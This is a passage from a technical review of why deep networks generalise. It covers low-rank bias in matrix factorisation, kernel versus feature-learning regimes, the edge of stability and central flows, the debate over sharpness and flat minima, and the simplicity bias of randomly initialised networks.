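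Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When they revealed few entries, networks with three or four factors predicted the missing entries much better than networks with two. With more entries revealed, all the networks did well. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review many analyses of deep linear networks and find the same greedy bias toward low rank. Small starting weights, depth, noisier gradients and weight decay all strengthen this bias. The growth equation applies only to gradient descent, so it can't show whether drawing factors at random until they fit the revealed entries would also give low rank.

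### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Two years earlier, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues had proposed a neater description in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They conjectured that with full-sized factors, tiny steps and starting weights close to zero, gradient descent converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If so, matrix factorisation would work like linear regression with a different norm, and guarantees based on small norms would apply to it.

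They proved the conjecture when the matrices that define the measurements commute (multiplying them in either order gives the same result). The simplest such case needs no matrices and can be shown with the earlier example of fitting 2a + b = 5, where gradient descent from zero found (2, 1). If one instead writes a = p² and b = q² and trains p and q, a and b grow exponentially, with a growing at twice the rate of b. Starting from a = b = 0.0001, training ends near (2.49, 0.016). As the starting values shrink toward zero, the result approaches (2.5, 0), the non-negative fit with the smallest sum of weights.

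Arora and colleagues found evidence against the general conjecture. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors, so the available theory predicted that depth would make no difference, but depth clearly mattered in their experiments. With many observed entries, gradient descent found the matrix of smallest nuclear norm, which was also the true low-rank matrix. With few entries, it found a matrix with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm matrix. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values once they are scaled to sum to 1. It is 2 for a matrix with exactly two nonzero singular values of equal size, and close to 1 when one singular value dominates.

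### A counterexample with one missing entry

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the matter with a two-by-two matrix. The observed entries are 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. The top-left entry, w, is missing. Every value of w fits the data, and the choice sets low norm against low rank:

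| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0. Gradient descent can instead send w to infinity, for this reason:

1. The determinant of any exact fit is w·0 − 1·1 = −1.
2. With two or more factors, a singular value slows down as it shrinks and never reaches zero. The determinant therefore never changes sign during training.
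3. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive. Once the two observed 1s are nearly right and the bottom-right entry is some small δ, a positive determinant requires w·δ to exceed about 1.
4. As training pushes δ towards 0, w must therefore grow beyond 1/δ. When δ is 0.01, w is already above about 100.

As one entry of a matrix grows without limit, every norm of the matrix does too, while the effective rank falls towards 1. With the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, and shrinking the weights does not change its sign. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. Their experiments showed the same divergence with more factors and other starting weights.

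Gradient descent can favour low rank over low nuclear norm even when an exact rank-1 fit exists, unlike in the case above, where none exists and training approaches a limit it cannot reach. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a four-by-four example in which the observed entries are all 1 or 100. One exact fit has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, and another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. In the limit as the starting weights go to zero, gradient descent converges to the rank-1 fit.

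These results show that gradient descent does not always act like a small penalty on some norm, even in linear networks. In the two-by-two problem, finite exact fits exist and a norm penalty would find one, but gradient descent moves away from them from half of all random starts. Growing weights alone would not have shown this, because the weights also grow forever in classification, where no finite weights minimise the loss. The smallest-norm theorem for linear regression and the margin theorems still hold, but they are not instances of a law that covers all networks.

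A guarantee based on the norm of the learned matrix would be useless here, but one based on rank might work. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 975 free parameters instead of 10,000, so low rank means low capacity. Razin and Cohen suggest that some notion of rank may explain generalisation more widely. In experiments, they found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to an unusual kind of nonlinear network. Researchers have not yet found the right definition of rank for commonly used networks.

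### How many examples each regime needs

Feature learning also changes how much data a network needs. Theorists often compare the two regimes on a single-index target, where the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction: y = φ(θ·x), with x drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Suppose φ(z) = z³ − 3z. These are the orders of magnitude, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

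| Method | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Network, using each example once | d² | 10,000 |
| Network, with a method that reuses examples | d | 100 |

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel's exponent is the degree of the polynomial. A kernel fixed in advance cannot concentrate on the one direction that matters, so it has to learn a general cubic function of 100 variables.

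The second row depends on the information exponent s, the lowest degree at which φ correlates with one of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. A hidden unit that starts in a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with θ. Training pulls it towards θ with a strength proportional to that overlap raised to the power s − 1. For z³ − 3z, s is 3, so with d = 100 the pull starts at about 0.01 of full strength. For z³, which correlates with z, s is 1 and the pull is strong from the start. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs roughly d^(s−1) steps when s is at least 2.

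Reusing examples removes much of this difficulty, because the updates can then depend on nonlinear functions of the label, such as its square, which may correlate with simpler functions of the hidden direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that about d examples are then enough for polynomial targets. For harder targets, they give a gradient-based method that matches the known lower limit for a broad family of algorithms. The method uses specially designed perturbations of the weights, so it shows what gradient training can achieve rather than what standard training does. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends the near-linear count to targets with several hidden directions, for which an earlier analysis needed d² examples.

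Sparse parity gives a similar comparison. Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a two-layer network trained with a sign-based version of stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(k−1) examples, which is 10,000 for d = 100 and k = 3. A kernel predictor trained on n examples is a combination of n functions that do not depend on the labels. The 161,700 possible three-way products are all uncorrelated, so n functions can capture at most n/161,700 of the target, averaged over those products. With 10,000 examples, this limit is about 6% for any kernel.

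Learning one part of a target can make the next part easier to learn. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains a three-way product, but each term adds only one new coordinate to those already learned. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines a target's leap as the largest number of new coordinates that must be learned at once, and conjectures that training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, where d is the input dimension. This function has a leap of 1, whereas x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about the training. The loss stays nearly flat until the network learns the next coordinates, then drops. With a fixed kernel, learning the first term does not speed up learning the others.

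### Which regime describes practical networks

The scale of the output determines which regime a very wide network is in. Simon and colleagues explain that multiplying the final layer by 1/√width leads to a fixed kernel, while multiplying it by 1/width makes the weights move further and the features change. The same effect appears at ordinary widths. In an experiment they reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions the smaller network uses.

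Whether a network learns features can affect its predictions on new inputs. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes networks trained on a continuous version of XOR with part of the input range held out. The correct output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Only the networks with small starting weights, which learned features, predicted the held-out part correctly. Feature learning helps most when the starting kernel is poorly suited to the task, but it can also lock in the wrong features early.

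Work from 2026 mostly places practical networks on the feature-learning side. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that they often operate far from the kernel limit, and Simon and colleagues say that kernel theory often overestimates how many examples networks need. They mention a likely exception in language-model fine-tuning, which starts from features built in pretraining and seems to be nearly linear in the weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between kernel behaviour and feature learning that depends on the absolute and relative sizes of the starting weights in different layers.

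*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that lazy networks learn no features, and defines features that change during training even at infinite width. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but that together the units change enough for the lower layers to learn. The disagreement is largely about what "feature" means. The kernel is constant under either definition, so the 6% limit in the parity example still applies.

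The kernel regime is the best understood, but most networks are trained outside it. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the kernel regime has a complete account of training and generalisation, while feature learning has no comparable tools. It adds that practitioners still apply weight decay by default in feature-learning networks, although the arguments that justify it for fixed kernels no longer hold there.

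## Step size, noise and flat minima

Most of the theory so far assumes steps so small that training follows a smooth path. In practice, the steps are larger, and their size limits which solutions gradient descent can settle on. The limit depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The sharpness of a weight setting is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

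### The 2/η condition

Suppose there is a single weight x and the loss is ½ax², which has its minimum at zero and curvature a. The slope is ax, so a step of size η moves x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is positive and below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so x converges to the minimum. If a is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away. With η = 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. The distance halves with each step at a = 15, but at a = 21 it grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

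With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent problems of this kind, one for each principal direction of curvature. A smooth loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, except by an improbable coincidence such as landing exactly on it.

In linear regression, the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a given step size satisfies this condition at every exact fit or at none. In a neural network, curvature varies between exact fits, so the step size becomes a source of implicit bias.

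### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually reaches 2/η even when training succeeds. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, a pattern they called progressive sharpening. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. Yet training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down over short periods but fell in the long run. This behaviour, called the edge of stability, appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer trained on text.

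Keeping the sharpness below the threshold would make training very slow. When one convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would take a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

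In another experiment, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold, which suggests that the larger steps had been limiting it.

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops late in training, as the margins grow. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wider networks and vanishes in the infinite-width limit where the kernel is constant. This source of bias therefore matters mainly outside the lazy regime.

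### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. A loss with two weights, ½wx² − 0.01w, illustrates how. (It simplifies an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*.) The curvature in the x direction is w, and the second term makes training increase w. One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

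x → (1 − ηw)x

w → w + η(0.01 − ½x²).

1. While x is close to zero, w rises steadily.
2. When w passes 2/η, x starts to alternate in sign and grow.
3. Once x is more than about 0.14 from zero, ½x² exceeds 0.01 and w starts to fall.
4. When w drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

The same thing happens for general losses because of the third-order terms. A swing of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where S is the sharpness, so each step also moves towards lower sharpness. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof covers only the case where a single direction is at the threshold, and they assume progressive sharpening without explaining it.

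Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handled any number of such directions by averaging over the swings. With one direction at the threshold, the averaged weights θ follow

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½q∇S],

where L is the training loss and q is the mean squared size of the swings. Only one value of q keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and in the two-weight example it is 0.02. The averaged path, called the central flow, is therefore gradient descent with a penalty on sharpness that nobody wrote into the objective. The equation accurately predicted both the long-term path of a vision transformer and the size of its swings. It describes the bias of practical networks in more detail than the margin theorems do, although its derivation is informal.

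Berthier derived the central flow as a limit in which the loss has a steep valley with a floor that slopes only slightly. Berthier describes the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, and it assumes that the limiting path stays within the stable region. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) does prove convergence at the threshold, under conditions it describes as mild.

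The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η, but in real training the sharpness overshoots and oscillates. Two newer models, *Rod Flow* (2026) and *Edge Flow* (2026), also track how the size of the swings changes, and Edge Flow reproduces the overshoot. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived both rod flow and central flow from a single function of two successive weight settings and showed that central flow averages rod flow over a longer timescale. They also derived versions of both for momentum and Adam.

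These models predict the path of training but not the test error. The 2021 edge-of-stability paper explicitly made no claim that sharpness is related to generalisation.

### The case for flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and the shift can raise the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but barely changes it at a flat one. Sharpness also appears in some PAC-Bayes bounds.

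Early experiments suggested that flatter minima generalise better. Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that networks trained with large batches generalised worse and reached sharper minima than those trained with small batches. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a comparison of more than 40 complexity measures in which measures of sharpness were the best predictors of generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss, improved test accuracy on several tasks.

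There are also theorems for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound for regression with a single input coordinate and noisy labels, where the learned function is piecewise linear. At any minimum with sharpness at most 2/η, the total change in the function's slope, with less weight given to changes near the edge of the data, is at most about 1/η plus a term for the noise and the fitting error.

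This bound prevents gradient descent with large steps from fitting noise exactly. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the label noise has typical size σ. A function that passes through every label has to change its slope by roughly σn at each input, or σn² in total. The bound allows this only if the step size η is of order 1/n² or smaller, however wide the network is. With larger steps, gradient descent can't converge to an exact fit, so neither benign nor tempered overfitting occurs.

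Away from the edges of the data, the generalisation gap of these solutions approaches zero as n grows. If the training loss also falls below the noise level, the squared error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate and faster than kernel ridge regression can achieve. In this setting, the implicit bias from the step size restricts training to a class of functions small enough for classical theory to give a useful guarantee.

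### The cost of more input dimensions

The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs gain coordinates. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that with d coordinates the gap still vanishes as the number of examples n grows, at a rate of n^(−1/(2d+2)) up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/(2d+2)) is 0.61 when d = 10 and 0.998 when d = 2,352, the size of the cropped CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee would be useless for those images.

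Liang and colleagues also showed that for the hardest targets the error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), so a better proof could not remove the problem. At that rate, with d = 10, halving the error takes about 45 times as much data. Solutions with small weight norms do not have this problem, so flatness is a much weaker constraint here than a small norm.

Sharpness depends on an average over the training examples. In high dimensions, a hidden unit's weights can easily point in a direction where only a few training inputs activate it. The unit can then have very large weights and fit the noise in those few labels while barely affecting the average. In one experiment, training with large steps produced many such units and a squared error of about 1.105, compared with 0.055 when an explicit penalty kept the weights small.

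Real images are spread unevenly through input space, which might help with generalisation guarantees. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies how the geometry of the data affects these guarantees, including when inputs are drawn from a mixture of low-dimensional balls.

The bias can also rule out functions that the network should learn. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate a certain function well unless the step size shrinks towards zero, but a stable network with two hidden layers can represent it.

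### Sharp minima that predict well

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its output weight by the same factor changes the sharpness without changing the function.

The network v·max(wx, 0) has one hidden unit. If it is trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1, using the loss ½(output − 1)², any positive v and w whose product is 1 fit the example exactly, and the sharpness at that solution is v² + w². The sharpness is 2 for v = w = 1 and 100.01 for v = 10 and w = 0.1, although the two networks give the same output on every input. Rescaling the weights this way can make almost any ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing its test error.

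One response is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. This "adaptive" sharpness is the same for both settings in the example. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

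- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, adaptive sharpness did not identify the most accurate on ImageNet. On images of a different kind, such as sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse.
- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

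These models had not necessarily reached a minimum, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Depending on whether they normalised the outputs, the correlation for the ResNets was 0.30 or −0.36. For the vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Within groups of ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, the correlation was strongly positive. This may explain the encouraging early results, which came mostly from small convolutional networks on small datasets.

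Adaptive sharpness did correlate with the step size, but large steps help in some settings and harm in others. In fine-tuning, for example, they can destroy useful pretrained features. A simple linear model shows why no single measure is likely to work everywhere. In that model, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, which is low for rules that use few inputs, and another equals the largest absolute weight, which is low for rules that spread their weight evenly. The true rule therefore determines which version predicts test error.

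### Flat minima that memorise

Dinh's objection leaves open whether the flattest solutions always predict well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that this can depend on a small change to the architecture. Their task was sparse parity with d input values, where the label was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by summing the curvatures in all the principal directions instead of taking the largest.

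For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, every exact fit of minimum sharpness provably has a test error of at most d/n, up to logarithmic factors. With bias terms in the hidden layer, some of the flattest exact fits memorise the training set and output zero on every other input, which counts as an error.

At an exact fit with squared loss, this sum equals

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

which is twice the average of the neural tangent kernel K(xᵢ, xᵢ) over the training inputs. It measures how sensitive the outputs on those inputs are to the weights and contains no information about other inputs. A bias term lets a hidden unit switch on for one training example and stay off everywhere else. A network of such units reaches the lowest possible sharpness, but so does a network of four units that computes the true rule. Without a bias term, each unit responds to about half of all inputs and, given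 enough examples, can't single one out.

Wen and colleagues then trained networks with SAM on 100 examples with d = 30:

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest exact fits predict well? | Did SAM's solution predict well? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

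Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit's outputs across the training set, and layer normalisation rescales all the hidden outputs for each input. In the network with bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution predicted much worse. With layer normalisation, SAM succeeded even though some equally flat solutions memorise, so something other than flatness must have determined which solution it found. Sharpness, which describes the curvature at a single point, also differs from the volume of weight settings that compute similar functions.

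### Whether training needs random minibatches

The 2/η threshold applies to full-batch training, so a bias against sharp minima doesn't require random minibatches. But minibatches do strengthen it. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the sharpness settles below 2/η in stochastic gradient descent. Noise in the gradient keeps adding to the swings along the sharpest direction. The swings can stay at a constant size only if the sharpness is low enough for each step to shrink them by as much as the noise enlarges them. The predicted distance below the threshold is

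ηβν/(4α),

where α is the strength of progressive sharpening, β is the squared length of ∇S, and ν is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction. Halving a small batch roughly doubles ν and so doubles this distance. The predictions agreed with measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. The quantity that does reach 2/η is "batch sharpness", which Andreyev and Beneventano identified in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024). It is the curvature of a minibatch's own loss in the direction of its own gradient, averaged over minibatches.

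Lower sharpness does not necessarily mean lower test error, so researchers have to test the value of minibatch noise directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that when large steps improve generalisation, the benefit is closely tied to the amount of noise. However, in 2022 Geiping and colleagues reported in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* that full-batch training on CIFAR-10 could match stochastic gradient descent once they added explicit regularisation. This fits the earlier finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that test error fell with width in almost the same way under full-batch training.

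Noise seems to matter even less when training uses each example only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2024), Vyas and colleagues argued that small-batch training then follows a noisier version of the path that large-batch training takes, and that the noise does not improve the learned function. Each batch is new to the network, so there is no gap between training and test error for the noise to reduce.

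## Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Removing minibatch noise or switching optimisers changes test error on standard image tasks surprisingly little. One explanation is that much of the bias exists before training, in the way a network's weights determine its function. The bias would then be architectural, meaning that it comes from the network's design rather than the optimiser.

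### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term parameter-function map for the rule that assigns a function to every weight setting. This map assigns some functions to far more weight settings than others.

Even a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs has such a bias. Suppose it outputs 1 if ax₁ + bx₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and that a and b are independent draws from the same distribution, symmetric around zero:

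| Function | Weights that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| 1 if either input is 1 | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy x₁ | a positive, b negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Copy x₂ | b positive, a negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| 1 if only x₁ is 1 | a positive, b negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1 if only x₂ is 1 | b positive, a negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

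The other ten of the 16 possible functions never occur. Suppose a training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the label 1. Of the six functions that do occur, three fit it: "either input", with probability 1/4, and the two copying functions, with probability 1/8 each. Dividing each probability by their total gives the Bayesian posterior, which is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The data eliminate some functions but leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so a bias in the untrained network carries over to the functions that fit.

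This matters for Neyshabur and colleagues' assertion that most weight settings that fit the data would overfit badly. Although most functions that fit the data predict badly, most weight settings that fit could still predict well if each function that predicts well has vastly more weight settings than each one that predicts badly.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in a network small enough that different random weights could be seen to give the same function. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one yes-or-no output. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network could express almost all of them.

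They drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and 10¹⁰ draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions appeared many times. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, roughly 10³⁶ times the uniform value. If the curve held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of 10¹⁰ can confirm at most the first ten.

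To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and ran a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which builds a dictionary of patterns in the string. The complexity is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the average number of dictionary entries from reading the string forwards and backwards. A string of 128 zeros has the minimum value, 7. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Results were similar with other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for the function, and with several distributions of the weights.

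### Why a frequent function must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. An idealised version of the argument uses the true Kolmogorov complexity:

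1. Suppose f has probability p. At most 1/p functions can be at least as probable, so f is among the first 1/p functions in a list ordered by probability.
2. Giving the position of f in that list takes about log₂(1/p) bits.
3. A program can generate the list from a description of the architecture and the weight distribution. This takes some number of bits, c, which is the same for every f.
4. So K(f) is at most about log₂(1/p) + c, and p is at most about 2^(−K(f) + c).

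The bound therefore prevents complex functions from being frequent, but it allows simple functions to be rare. It does not prove that networks are biased, because a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it. It is also uninformative unless c is much smaller than K(f), which is hard to guarantee for strings of only 128 bits. For the small network, the measured frequencies are better evidence of bias than the theorem is.

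### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each simple function is far more probable than each complex one, random weights can still be more likely to give a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1 − α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.8, a given function of complexity 50 is about 10¹² times as likely as a given function of complexity 100. But the network is still about 1,000 times as likely to produce any function of complexity 100 as any function of complexity 50, when the probabilities of all functions at each level are added up.

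Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found both situations in networks with the same architecture. They used ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and varied its scale. At scale 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At scale 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions together made up most of the total probability.

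They then trained networks from both starting scales to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the remaining 64. On simple targets, the networks that started at scale 8 did much worse than the others. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training inputs would do no better than chance on the other 64.

The scale of the starting weights also changes how gradient descent behaves, so this comparison alone does not prove that the prior (the distribution of functions before training) caused the difference. But Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, they averaged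 this probability over the five most accurate functions they knew of and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level. This rough approximation reproduced the main differences between the two scales, between targets and between training set sizes.

The pattern also held in larger tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger starting weights and more layers raised the test error. Mingard and colleagues could measure these networks' prior over complexity but could not calculate the corresponding predictions.

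### Activation functions and weight scale

Not all neural networks tend to give simple functions when their weights are random. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures, mostly with two inputs, and plotted each network's output as an image. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the image, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed.

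| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low complexity at any depth or weight scale tested |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight scale |
| Residual connections (shortcuts between layers) | Lower complexity |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as in gating | Higher complexity |
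| Width | No effect |

In a ReLU network without bias terms, larger weights only rescale the output. With tanh units, larger weights turn smooth slopes into abrupt steps, and each additional layer can multiply the number of steps.

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of different frequencies, with no preference among them. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but they found it practically useless. Gradient descent alone is therefore unlikely to supply a strong enough preference for simplicity. The measurements with random weights involve no training, so they are distinct from the spectral bias described earlier, which concerns the frequencies a network learns first.

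ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation are all common in practice, so most networks in use are biased towards simplicity. This bias helps only if the target is simple in a matching sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their small network predicted random targets no better than guessing. Teney and colleagues report that architectures biased towards complex functions can do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where the output changes abruptly with the inputs. They also found that different architectures produce visibly different patterns that a single complexity score misses, so matching the target's complexity is "hardly sufficient" for good prediction.

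### Trained networks compared with Bayesian sampling

Even if simple functions fill most of the weight space, gradient descent could still find complex ones. To test this, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the functions that training finds with those that random weights would give if they also fit the training data. The main experiment trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones, and tested it on 100 more. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

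They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and drew a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. They repeated the comparison with 20% of the training labels randomised and 50 test images:

| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error, Bayesian samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of trained networks whose function appeared in both samples | 97.70% | 24.3% |
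| Share of Bayesian samples whose function appeared in both samples | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With true labels, both methods concentrated on the same few functions. Only 913 functions appeared in both samples, and a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of stochastic gradient descent.

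With noisy labels, the agreement largely disappeared. Training still found nearly all the functions that were common in the Bayesian sample, but about three-quarters of the time it ended at a function that was not in that sample, and it made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias, because noise reduces the differences in probability between functions that fit. With clean labels, those probabilities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, enough to outweigh other influences on training.

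Mingard and colleagues drew the Bayesian samples from a Gaussian process instead of from real networks. The Gaussian process is the joint Gaussian distribution that a random network's outputs on any set of inputs follow in the limit of infinite width. In the main experiment, they also treated the labels as numerical targets of +1 and −1. This requires outputs near those values, whereas random weights that classify the training images correctly could give outputs of any size. For cross-entropy loss, they required only correct classification, but had to estimate the probabilities with a further approximation, and the agreement was looser.

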